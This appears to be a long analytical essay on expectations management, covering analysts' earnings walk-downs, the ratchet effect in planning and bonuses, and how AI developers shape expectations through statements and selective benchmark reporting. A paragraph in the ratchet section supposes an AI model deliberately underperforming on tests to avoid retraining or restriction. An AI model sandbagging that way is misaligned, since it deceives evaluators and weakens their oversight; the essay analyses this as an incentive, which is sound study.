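This is a good reason not to assume that companies managed every forecast that fell, but it explains the early optimism better than the late pessimism. Forecasters who are only learning about a downturn should end up close to actual earnings, with no particular tendency to finish below them. Surprise recessions also don't explain why final forecasts became too low in the 1990s and not before. Patatoukas and colleagues don't reject the idea that managers and analysts play an expectations game.

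### Do individual analysts walk their forecasts down?

The consensus can fall even if few analysts cut their own forecasts from above the eventual result to below it. *Understanding Analyst Behavior* (Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn, 2022) therefore compares individual analysts' first and last forecasts of a company's annual earnings, using 182,712 pairs from 2002 to 2017, after Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect.

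Only 23.6% of the pairs went from too high to too low. Another 24.5% stayed too high, 12.3% went from too low to too high, and the largest group, 39.6%, stayed too low. (Jensen and colleagues count a forecast that was exactly right as too high, so the 23.6% leaves out walk-downs that ended exactly on target. Richardson and colleagues do the reverse.) Few analysts habitually walked forecasts down, and about 10 of the 4,459 did it every time.

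Jensen and colleagues conclude that the walk-down is not pervasive and doesn't look strategic. They note that walk-downs were slightly less common when managers gave guidance during the year (22.9%) than when they didn't (24.1%).

That comparison is misleading, because forecasts were less likely to start too high in years with guidance, and a forecast has to start too high before anyone can walk it down. The counts that Jensen and colleagues report for each group allow a better comparison:

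| | No guidance | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast too high | 52% | 42% |
| Final forecast too low, given that the first was too high | 46% | 54% |
| Final forecast too low, whatever the first was | 59% | 69% |

So when a forecast started too high, it was more likely to end too low if managers gave guidance. Guidance may not have caused the difference, because forecasts for companies that gave it were more accurate from the start, and a forecast that is only slightly too high needs only a small cut to become too low. But the data don't support the claim that guidance and walk-downs are unrelated.

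In the full sample, about 49% of the forecasts that started too high ended too low, while only 24% of those that started too low ended too high. If analysts were moving towards the true figure with no preference for ending above or below it, the two rates should be closer together.

Jensen and colleagues found that most beatable forecasts in their sample were beatable all along. They also found that forecasts which started too low were much more likely to end just below the result than just above it. An analyst who wants to help a company can produce this pattern by starting low and raising the forecast a little less than the news justifies. Anyone who looks only for falling forecasts will miss it. The pattern fits the definition of bar-shaping if the company encouraged it, but analysts may also have stayed low out of caution.

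### Why managers might guide down in private and up in public

*Expectations Management* (Versano and Trueman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which managers try to influence forecasts even though investors are fully rational and so should see through a walk-down that everyone knows about.

In the model, a company's earnings have two parts:

earnings = quality + conditions

Quality lasts, at least partly, into the next period. Conditions, such as a temporary boom in the industry, don't. The analyst learns about conditions and forecasts earnings accordingly, so investors can estimate quality by subtracting the forecast from the earnings. If accounts are perfectly accurate and the manager stays silent, the share price after results is

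price = earnings + p × (earnings − forecast)

Here p is the share of quality that carries over into the next period, and all amounts are measured relative to what everybody expected at the outset. Suppose earnings are 10 and p = 0.5. After a forecast of 6, investors infer a quality of 4 and the price is 12. After a forecast of 4, they infer a quality of 6 and the price is 13. The same earnings lead to a higher price after a lower forecast because a company has to be better to earn 10 in worse conditions. Rational investors therefore have a reason to reward a company for beating its forecast.

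If the manager can talk privately to the analyst, a pessimistic message lowers the forecast. Investors don't hear the message, so they partly mistake the low forecast for a sign of bad conditions. The manager therefore guides the analyst toward a lower forecast in private.

The manager has reason to be gloomy only in private, because investors hear public guidance and allow for its effect on the analyst. They can't hear the private message, so they use the public guidance to guess at it. Suppose the analyst forecasts 6 and investors believe the manager was upbeat in private. They will conclude that the analyst's own information about conditions must have been bleak, since the forecast was only 6 despite the manager's optimism. Bleak conditions make the company's earnings more impressive, so the manager wants investors to believe the private message was upbeat. Upbeat public guidance helps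 to persuade them.

If both kinds of bias have equal downsides for the manager, the private bias is larger because it affects the forecast directly. The public bias exists only because of the private one, so a rule that limits private conversations, such as Regulation Fair Disclosure, should reduce both.

On average, managers gain nothing by shading their guidance down, because investors expect it and correct for the usual amount. But a manager who stopped would be worse off, because investors would still apply the correction to guidance that didn't need it. Managers would be better off if they could all commit to stopping.

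The result also depends on accurate accounts. If reported earnings are very noisy, investors use the analyst's forecast as evidence of what the company really earned, and a higher forecast then raises the share price. Let Q be the variance of quality and N the variance of the accounting noise. When the manager stays silent, each extra point on the forecast changes the price by

(N − p × Q) ÷ (Q + N)

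With Q = 1 and p = 0.5, this is −0.5 when there is no noise and +0.25 when N = 1, and it changes sign at N = 0.5. Above that level, managers would guide analysts up in private and investors down in public, the opposite of what they do when accounts are accurate.

The AT&T allegations fit the model's account of private guidance, but its account of public guidance has less support. Tan, Libby and Hunton, in *When Do Analysts Adjust for Biases in Management Guidance?*, cite several studies that found managers' guidance tends to be too low, and at least one of those studies looked at public announcements. Real managers may care about things the model leaves out, such as a simple headline saying that the company beat analysts' forecasts.

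Still, the model is a reason to be cautious about evidence from public statements. If a company's managers are upbeat in public but gloomy on the phone with analysts, someone who reads only the public guidance will think the company is raising the forecasts it has to beat.

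## Why holding back now can pay when past results set the next target

Besides lowering the standard with words, as in a walk-down, an evaluated party can keep it low by performing below its ability, because people often base the next target on the last performance. Economists call the resulting incentive to hold back the ratchet effect.

The idea comes from central planning. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, wrote that almost all economic planning uses current performance to set future targets. He modelled an enterprise that weighs the rewards for doing better now against the higher targets it will face later as a result. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote a 1958 summary of how Soviet managers handled this trade-off: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

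### What one more unit is worth

Suppose a party gains 1 for every unit by which its result beats the target and loses 1 for every unit by which it falls short. After each period, the target moves a fraction L of the way towards the latest result:

next target = target + L × (result − target)

One more unit of output now brings in 1 straight away. It also raises the next target by L, the one after that by L(1 − L), the following one by L(1 − L)², and so on, because each later adjustment wears away part of the rise. If a reward of 1 next period is worth d today, the higher targets cost the party

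dL + d²L(1 − L) + d³L(1 − L)² + … = dL ÷ (1 − d(1 − L))

Subtracting this from 1 gives

value of one more unit = (1 − d) ÷ (1 − d(1 − L))

With d = 0.9 and L = 0.5, the higher targets cost 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82, so the extra unit is worth only 0.18. Other values give:

| | L = 0 (fixed target) | L = 0.1 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| d = 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
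| d = 0.99 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The ratchet weakens incentives most for parties that care a lot about the future. A manager about to retire puts little weight on the future (d is close to zero) and can beat the target by as much as possible, because someone else will inherit the new target.

### When holding back pays

The value of an extra unit is small in some of these cases, but it is positive whenever d is below 1. A party for whom performing takes no effort therefore has no reason to hold back under this scheme.

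That changes if each extra unit takes more effort than the last, because the party will stop when the effort of producing another unit would outweigh the reward. It stops when that effort reaches 1 with a fixed target, but at 0.18 with the ratchet, measured in the same units as the reward. If the effort per extra unit rises in proportion to output, the party will produce only 18% as much under the ratchet as it would with a fixed target.

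When a reward depends on reaching a threshold, holding back can be worthwhile even if producing more takes no extra effort. For example, a factory might earn a bonus for reaching its target and nothing extra for exceeding it. This year's target is 100 units. The factory can make 120 this year because supplies are good, but only 100 next year. If it makes 120 and L = 0.5, the target rises to 110 and the factory misses next year's bonus. If it makes 100, the target stays at 100 and the factory earns the bonus in both years.

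AI systems have no obvious equivalent of getting tired, although training can create something similar by penalising long answers. If evaluators only compare a model's score with its previous score, and higher is always better, the model has little reason to underperform. It could have a reason if a score above some level led the developer to retrain it, remove an ability or restrict its use, and the model preferred to avoid that. The model would also need to have some idea of where the cut-off was and to care about what happened after the test. A model with no stake in later tests or in its successors has a d of zero, so the ratchet alone gives it no incentive to hold back. Experiments on sandbagging can test whether real models meet these conditions.

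Developers, unlike models, clearly have to spend money to get better results. They need staff time and computing power, and they may also have to pay for stronger safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold.

### Why evaluators don't leave the target alone

An evaluator could avoid the ratchet effect by promising not to use past results against anyone. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyses what happens when the evaluator can't make that promise.

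The model has a planner, a factory and two periods. The factory knows whether it is efficient, but the planner doesn't. The planner wants output from either type, so it has to offer terms that an inefficient factory would accept. An efficient factory makes a profit on those terms. The planner tightens the terms once it recognises a factory as efficient, and the profit disappears.

Suppose an efficient factory earns a profit of 50 in the first period if it produces as much as it profitably can, but only 25 if it copies an inefficient factory's output. In the second period, it earns nothing if the planner has learned that it is efficient, and 40 if the planner still can't tell. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, that 40 is worth 36 today, which is more than the 25 the factory gives up by hiding its efficiency, so it hides.

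The outcome depends on how much hiding costs. Say that a factory which has fully convinced the planner of its inefficiency makes 50 in the second period, worth 45 today. Then:

- If hiding costs less than 36, efficient factories always hide, and the planner learns nothing from low output.
- If it costs more than 45, they never hide, and output reveals which type a factory is.
- If it costs between 36 and 45, they hide some of the time. Low output then makes the planner fairly confident that a factory is inefficient, but not certain.

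The planner can discourage factories from hiding their efficiency by paying more per unit in the first period, which usually makes underproducing more expensive. Freixas and colleagues show that, under a plausible assumption about costs, the planner should pay at least as much per unit as it would if there were no second period. Sometimes the planner does better to offer terms so tough that inefficient factories shut down, because an efficient factory would then have to stop producing to pass for inefficient.

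The planner would always prefer to be able to commit, since it could then promise what it would have done anyway, or something better. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely commit. Factories may not believe the promise, a new planner may not feel bound by it, and a plan that covers every future contingency is expensive to draw up. Laffont and Tirole (1988) make a similar point about private organisations, where contracts leave some people discretion that they can use to exploit what others have revealed.

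Some evaluators of AI are even less able than the planner to hold their standard fixed. A testing organisation can publish a pass mark and stick to it, but users and investors have made no promises about what they will expect from the next model, and someone who has just seen a model score 80 can hardly go back to expecting 70.

### Targets in English hospitals and ambulance services

In the early 2000s, the British government gave each public health care organisation in England a star rating based on about 50 targets. Managers of organisations that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. One target required ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, before the ratings, some services managed only about 40%. By the end of 2002–03, when the target had become central to their rating, the worst managed nearly 70%.

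Bevan and Hood argue that ambulance services tried to reach the 75% target but not to exceed it. This is a threshold effect, and the ratchet probably contributed little to it. The target had been 75% since 1996, so a service that reached 85% had no particular reason to expect a harder one. Stopping at 75% also isn't necessarily a trick, since a service that has met its target may have better uses for its money.

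Other behaviour was clearly worse. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, and some services' records showed a jump in the number of responses at exactly eight minutes. Official figures for 2004–05 showed hospital emergency departments meeting their four-hour target for 96% of patients, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been there for four hours or less. In the studies that Bevan and Hood review, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their targets. Most of this gaming inflated the reported results without changing the target.

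There is less evidence of a ratchet in English health care. Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998), in *The NHS Performance Framework*, warned that targets based on year-on-year improvement give managers little reason to do well now. Bevan and Hood cite later work by the same researchers that found clear ratchet effects in cost targets during the 1990s.

A single target for every organisation lets the best performers ease off, while a target based on an organisation's own record gives it a reason to hide how good it is. Bevan and Hood point out that fixing either problem tends to make the other worse.

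### Talking down a bonus target

Executives' bonuses show more clearly how a party can influence its own target. American boards usually set the year's bonus targets in the first quarter, and many base them on earnings per share. Martin, Seo and colleagues find in *Earnings Performance Targets in Annual Incentive Plans and Management Earnings Guidance* that boards rely on information from both managers and analysts, and give more weight to whichever is more precise.

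An earlier version of the study, *Pessimistic Earnings Guidance before Annual Incentive Plan Approval*, compares 11,866 earnings forecasts that managers issued between 2006 and 2015. At companies whose bonus plans had an earnings-per-share target but no revenue target, guidance was lower in the 90 days before the board approved the plan than at other times. The difference was 0.16% of the share price, or 16 cents for a $100 share, which is about 19% of a standard deviation. In the usual walk-down, low guidance comes later in the year.

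The averages show how the guidance could reach the target. Scaled to a $100 share, they were:

| | Earnings per share |
|---|---|
| Analysts' forecast before the guidance | $7.09 |
| Managers' guidance | $6.79 |
| Analysts' forecast after the guidance | $6.94 |
| Bonus target set by the board | $6.72 |

Analysts moved their forecasts about halfway towards the guidance, which implies a weight w of roughly 0.5 in the formula for the bar. They responded about as strongly at other times of year, so they don't seem to have allowed for the managers' extra motive. The bonus target followed the analysts' new forecast more closely than it followed the guidance. Guidance that was one standard deviation lower was associated with about $117,600 more in bonus above the planned amount, or 4% of average cash pay.

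Managers could therefore influence their own target, and it appears to have moved. The evidence that they intended this comes from the pattern of low guidance. It was more pronounced when more bonus money was at stake and when the company had missed its target the year before. It did not occur at companies whose bonuses depended on revenue rather than earnings per share.

The missing effect in that last comparison helps rule out the idea that managers are simply pessimistic early in the year, but it doesn't show that they leave revenue targets alone. The study looked only at earnings guidance, which would be a clumsy way to lower a revenue target. Managers may talk down revenue forecasts instead.

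The study counts guidance as pessimistic whenever it is below the analysts' forecast, even if it turns out to be accurate. The extra pessimism before board meetings appeared only where analysts had been relatively optimistic, judged by the company's eventual earnings. Some of these managers may therefore have been correcting a real mistake, but they seem to have been keener to correct it when their bonuses were about to be set.

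The study found no similar pattern for 2001–2005, before new rules made companies disclose their bonus targets. It suggests that disclosure pushed boards towards analysts' forecasts because those were easier to defend to shareholders. But it relied on guessed dates for the earlier board meetings, and wrong guesses could have hidden an effect.

### Do managers hold back real results?

A company can issue gloomy guidance without producing less, whereas the ratchet effect in the strict sense involves doing less than one could. Kim, Matějka and Park (2023), in *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty*, looked for this effect in the bonus plans of 630 American companies. Missing the annual earnings target cuts a chief executive's cash pay by an average of $714,000, or about 29%.

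Researchers found that an unusually strong third quarter was often followed by an unusually weak fourth quarter. The pattern was strongest when the target was moderately hard, which is when the last few months matter most. Managers who are already sure of their bonus may be holding earnings back to avoid a tougher target next year. They may also be saving earnings for a year when they need them, because most plans pay no extra bonus for results above a cap.

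*The Ratchet Effect*, based on nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, challenges this whole account. Targets rose after a good year, but managers rated the new targets as easier, so the paper rejects the ratchet hypothesis. A target can rise and still become easier if performance has risen by more. For instance, if a manager's output rises permanently from 100 to 120 and the target rises from 100 to 110, the manager now has 10 units to spare.

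This is strong evidence that companies don't raise targets for their best managers as sharply as the planner does for efficient factories. The effect was larger where long-term promises were more credible, as one would expect if commitment solves the problem. This is weaker evidence that holding back would not have benefited managers. The manager in the example would have had 20 units to spare after hiding the improvement, and it is hard to learn from a survey what target a manager would have faced after a worse year.

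### A developer's next model

People who follow AI expect each model to be better than the last, so they often judge a release by the size of the improvement. Suppose users expect a gain of 8 points per release, and a developer has 16 points ready and thinks it will find another 8 before the following release. If it releases all 16 now, it beats expectations by 8. With L = 0.5, users' expectations move halfway toward that result, to 12, and the next gain of 8 falls short by 4.

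If the developer holds back 4 points from the first release, both releases gain 12. The first beats expectations by 4. Users then expect the second to gain 10, so it beats expectations by 2. The total gain is the same as without holding back, but the developer has two successes instead of a success and a disappointment. Users will then expect the third release to gain 11 instead of 10, so the developer has put off part of the problem.

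This is only an incentive, and no one seems to have measured a case of a developer acting on it. A developer that holds a model back may just need more time to test it or make it cheaper to run.

Rivals also weaken the incentive. Let r be the share of the bar's movement that depends on the developer's own last result, with rivals' results accounting for the rest. One more unit of performance is then worth

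1 − r × dL ÷ (1 − d(1 − L))

With d = 0.9 and L = 0.5, the value rises from 0.18 when only the developer's own record counts (r = 1) to 0.59 when r = 0.5 and 0.84 when r = 0.2. A developer in a crowded field gets little protection from holding back, because its competitors' releases will raise expectations regardless. Holding back also risks losing customers to those competitors.

Laboratory evidence is consistent with this, though it concerns workers and employers. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. The mechanism is probably different, since a worker who reveals a talent can take it to another employer, but in both cases the party being judged has less to gain from hiding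 what it can do.

Competition gives much less protection when evaluators compare a developer mainly with its own past. For example, investors who look at a company's revenue growth will base next year's target largely on this year's revenue, so r stays close to 1 however many rivals the company has.

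## What developers say before their results arrive

A finance chief who gets analysts to lower their earnings forecasts is mostly thinking of investors, who will compare the company's earnings with the average forecast. An AI developer describing its next model is speaking to several audiences that reward different things.

Investors and customers often commit money before they can judge a model properly, so developers profit from high expectations immediately. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had a financial reason not to call the model unremarkable. Investors valued the company at $300 billion, and it was reportedly discussing a share sale that would value it at $500 billion, amid what Fortune (2025) called a "ruthless race for AI dominance".

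A developer's modest forecast may reassure a regulator or safety evaluator. It doesn't change a capability threshold, but it could affect how hard people test. Suppose the threshold is 65 and a model capable of 68 scores 60 on a first, weak attempt. An evaluator who expected 70 will suspect poor elicitation and try again, but one whom the developer told to expect 60 may stop there. This is a possibility that researchers have not observed.

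A developer also has a reason to hide its strengths, because rivals pay attention to what it says. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

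A public statement reaches all these audiences, so a developer can't easily sound strong to one and weak to another. Doing so is easier in private, and in Versano and Trueman's model, managers are pessimistic in private while sounding optimistic in public. The public record may therefore leave out the guidance that matters most.

### Four statements from 2025 and 2026

On January 20, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked his followers on X to "pls chill and cut your expectations 100x!" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x" amid AGI hype*, 2025). He added that OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and would not deploy it the next month.

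Altman had a good innocent reason to lower expectations. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that rumours of a secret breakthrough had gone viral, and that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had complained about vague hype three days earlier. But OpenAI had helped to create those expectations. Its employees had been posting teasers, and earlier that month Altman had written that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Altman's post was right that OpenAI would not deploy AGI in February, but nobody can check the "100x" because it has no unit.

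In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-5 was coming soon but that OpenAI wanted "to set accurate expectations" and didn't "plan to release a model with IMO gold level of capability for many months". His announcement appears on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. News sites repeated the warning, including Engadget in *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*.

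Without that warning, many people would have assumed that GPT-5 could do what the experimental model had just done. GPT-5 came out on August 7, and Fortune described it as OpenAI's most powerful and fastest model yet. That is compatible with the warning, which concerned only one ability. The announcement also revealed that OpenAI had something better that it hadn't released. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog included the inference that GPT-5 might be well behind the company's internal models. The same few sentences could therefore lower the standard for the product and raise people's opinion of the developer.

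Meta made its statement on an earnings call on January 28, 2026, after a year of rebuilding its AI programme. According to the company's transcript, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected the first new models to be "good but, more importantly," to show "the rapid trajectory that we're on". He then expected Meta to "steadily push the frontier" during the year. Meta was asking investors for a lot of patience, as it forecast capital spending of up to $135 billion for 2026, compared with $72 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

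Meta released the first model, Muse Spark, on April 8. It scored 52 on an index that combines several tests, behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) announced that "Meta is back". Meta's shares rose 6.5% that day, although SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026) notes that the Nasdaq rose 2.8%. That leaves 3.7 points for Meta's own news, and there is no way to tell how much of that came from low expectations and how much from a decent model.

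"Good" was a fair description of Muse Spark, which did well on health questions but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task by itself. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta presented it as validating a new design on which it would build larger models. Its later claims were less modest. On the next earnings call, Meta (2026) told investors that the release showed it was "on track to build a leading lab". Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that by July Meta was claiming an updated version surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

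On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the computing power used to train the company's models had typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that "in many cases they used considerably less".

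Kaplan raised the subject in reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that developers pace themselves using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan said loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives one comparison, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Kaplan attributed the low compute figures to better algorithms.

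The correction changed at least one outside estimate. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, based partly on what such models cost to run. After Kaplan's post, he halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. He also cut his forecast for the company's next very large training run from 6 × 10²⁷ operations to 1.5 × 10²⁷. He pointed out that, given the word "most", Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10²⁶.

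This probably didn't make any standard easier for Anthropic to meet. The models were already out, so the statement couldn't change what people expected them to score. If a model of known ability took a third of the computing power that observers had assumed, they should expect more from the next big training run, since each operation adds more ability than they thought. The statement also didn't reassure people worried about safety. backslashN, who wrote the thread, called it "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters.

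### Optimism about the future and caution about the next release

Altman and Zuckerberg were both more ambitious about the distant future than about the next product. In September 2024, four months before he asked for lower expectations, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Someone can expect a great deal by 2030 and little next month without having revised either forecast. In a corporate walk-down, early optimism also gives way to caution, but the forecasts are all for the same result.

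The history of a single model is more informative. Altman played GPT-5 down at Davos in January 2024, saying it "will be okay". The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge complained at the time that AI chiefs raise expectations and then try to calm everyone down. Altman was cautious again in July 2025, a few weeks before the launch. So his caution began more than a year and a half before GPT-5 appeared, far earlier than one would expect in a walk-down. Meta's language became more confident after its model came out, which is consistent with having beaten expectations, but also with simply promoting a product.

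All four statements could have influenced expectations, but only Anthropic's has a before-and-after estimate, which came from one commenter. OpenAI openly meant to change what people expected of GPT-5, but it may have wanted those expectations to be accurate rather than easy to beat. The four statements also can't show how often developers do this, because anyone looking for cautious remarks will find some and overlook the boasts.

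### How forecasts for 2025 compared with the results

A better test would score many forecasts against the results. Epoch AI, a research group, has published something close to this with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, comparing what 421 people had forecast for the end of 2025 with what happened. The forecasts covered benchmarks for machine-learning research (RE-Bench), fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), using a computer (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath).

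| | Median forecast | Actual result | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |

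The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high and the one for Cybench was much too low. These errors don't show a walk-down, and wouldn't even if every forecast had been too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a walk-down would mean that forecasts started at 88% and fell to perhaps 80% just before the year's best model scored 81%. The survey recorded the 88% forecast but no later ones. It also had no question about whether anyone had relied on what developers said.

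Stock-market analysts' annual forecasts usually start too high, whereas most of these long-range forecasts started about right or too low. That is slightly surprising, because the participants were unusually bullish about AI, with half expecting machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But five benchmarks from one year are too few to generalise from, especially as scores on them tend to rise together.

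Participants seem to have overestimated how much developers would shape the standard they are judged by. Many who explained their Cybench forecasts expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks the forecast was too low mainly because participants overestimated this reluctance and because people called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its trend. The same suspicion may also be a small part of why participants gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. In both cases, developers reported strengths that it might have suited them not to disclose.

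The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Outdated information can keep expectations low even without guidance from developers, though most of the error here came from growth that hardly anyone foresaw.

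### Whether a developer can afford to look weak

Perhaps competition prevents AI developers from lowering expectations. A developer that calls its next model mediocre may lose investors, customers and attention to a rival before the model comes out. If so, the concern in AI should be hype rather than walk-downs.

The objection can be put as an inequality. Let c be what a developer loses before launch for each point by which it lowers its guidance, and b what it gains at launch for each point by which it beats the bar. As before, w is the weight that people give to the guidance. Lowering it pays only if

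w × b > c

With w = 0.5, underselling helps only if a point of pleasant surprise does more than twice as much good as a point of lost enthusiasm does harm. That probably isn't true for a flagship model sold to the public. Khadpe and colleagues found that interest in trying a chatbot roughly halved when its description made it sound less competent, and more recent experiments suggest that modest underselling doesn't even improve users' ratings. So the objection is convincing for claims about how good a new product will be overall, particularly just before a funding round.

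This argument is much weaker for financial results. Listed companies also compete for capital, yet analysts' final forecasts for them still became slightly too low in the 1990s. Growth companies have the most to lose from disappointing investors, so they have a strong reason to give low revenue guidance for the next quarter while promising a great deal for the next decade. An AI developer that sells shares to the public will have the same reason to give low guidance, whatever it claims about its models.

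Competition also does little to stop a developer from playing down dangerous abilities. Few customers choose a model because it can explain how to make a pathogen, so a developer that plays down this ability loses few sales, and even fewer if it does so privately with an evaluator. Skill at hacking or AI research worries safety teams but also impresses buyers and investors, which gives developers a commercial reason to advertise it. This may be why the forecasters who expected developers to stay silent about Cybench were wrong.

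Competition sometimes leads a developer to conceal what it can do. Anthropic said it redacted details because they could help other developers catch up. METR, its evaluator, had already seen the evidence, but readers of the public version had less evidence for judging how fast the company was moving. Those readers include the people who forecast its next results.

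## Selective disclosure and weak comparisons

A developer can look better than it should without forecasting anything or publishing false numbers, because it chooses which test results to announce and, usually, what to compare them with. Both choices affect the standard it is judged by. For example, a rival's score is easier to beat if the rival's model is a year old, and a safety test is hard to fail if nobody has defined what counts as failing.

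### Which tests go into the announcement

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 prominent developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in the announcement of only one model.

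Even the most popular benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose their benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, so someone who wants to compare two new models will often find few shared results.

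Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was built to measure coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding test. Others put it under reasoning or agentic work, and xAI moved it from "Coding" in one release to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another.

Some of this variety has legitimate causes. The 139 models include ones that produce images, audio or video, and a mathematics exam is irrelevant to a speech model. Old tests stop being informative once most models get nearly everything right, and better ones replace them. The 63.2% figure also gives a test that one developer used once the same weight as a test that every developer used, so a developer that reports ten standard benchmarks and one of its own still raises the figure.

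Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" for market positioning. The counts are better evidence that developers use benchmarks flexibly than that market positioning is their motive. Showing that developers pick flattering tests would require the results they left out, and the study collected only what they announced. It also excluded model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release, which may contain some of the missing scores.

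A simple calculation shows how much selection could matter. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but on any single test one of them scores higher, because of luck or because the test happens to suit it. Suppose also that these gaps are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a developer runs ten tests and publishes the five on which its model compares best, its model will show an average lead of about 3 points. With 20 tests to choose from, the best five will show a lead of about 5. A marketing team that simply features its strongest results will produce the same lead without planning to.

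### Sound figures from a biased selection

The individual scores seem to be mostly right. Epoch AI compared developers' figures with its own runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions that ranked second in popularity in Baack and colleagues' data. It took one leading model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
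| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Because of the margin of error, the check could not have detected an exaggeration smaller than roughly 4 to 6 points for any one model. Six of the seven developers' own figures were higher than those from the check, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher, but chance could easily produce that.

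For the eighth figure, Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's result that Mistral had endorsed, because Mistral had not published a GPQA result for its model. This is the lowest score in the table, as one would expect if companies leave out their bad results. But Mistral's model was also the oldest of the eight, and one omission is weak evidence of such a pattern.

Developers also have the least to gain by cheating on tests like GPQA Diamond, because anyone can rerun them. The result is probably weaker evidence about tests that developers write themselves. Baack and colleagues found that OpenAI's announcements highlighted ten such tests.

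The two studies are compatible, because a developer whose reported scores all pass Epoch AI's check could still have chosen the five best out of 20. Checking the published scores more carefully would never reveal this selection, and detecting it would require knowing which tests the developer ran.

### Comparisons with weaker rivals and methods

Developers can make a model look better by choosing which models to compare it with, as well as which tests to report. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* examines several cases up to 2024. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Opus scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find both scores.

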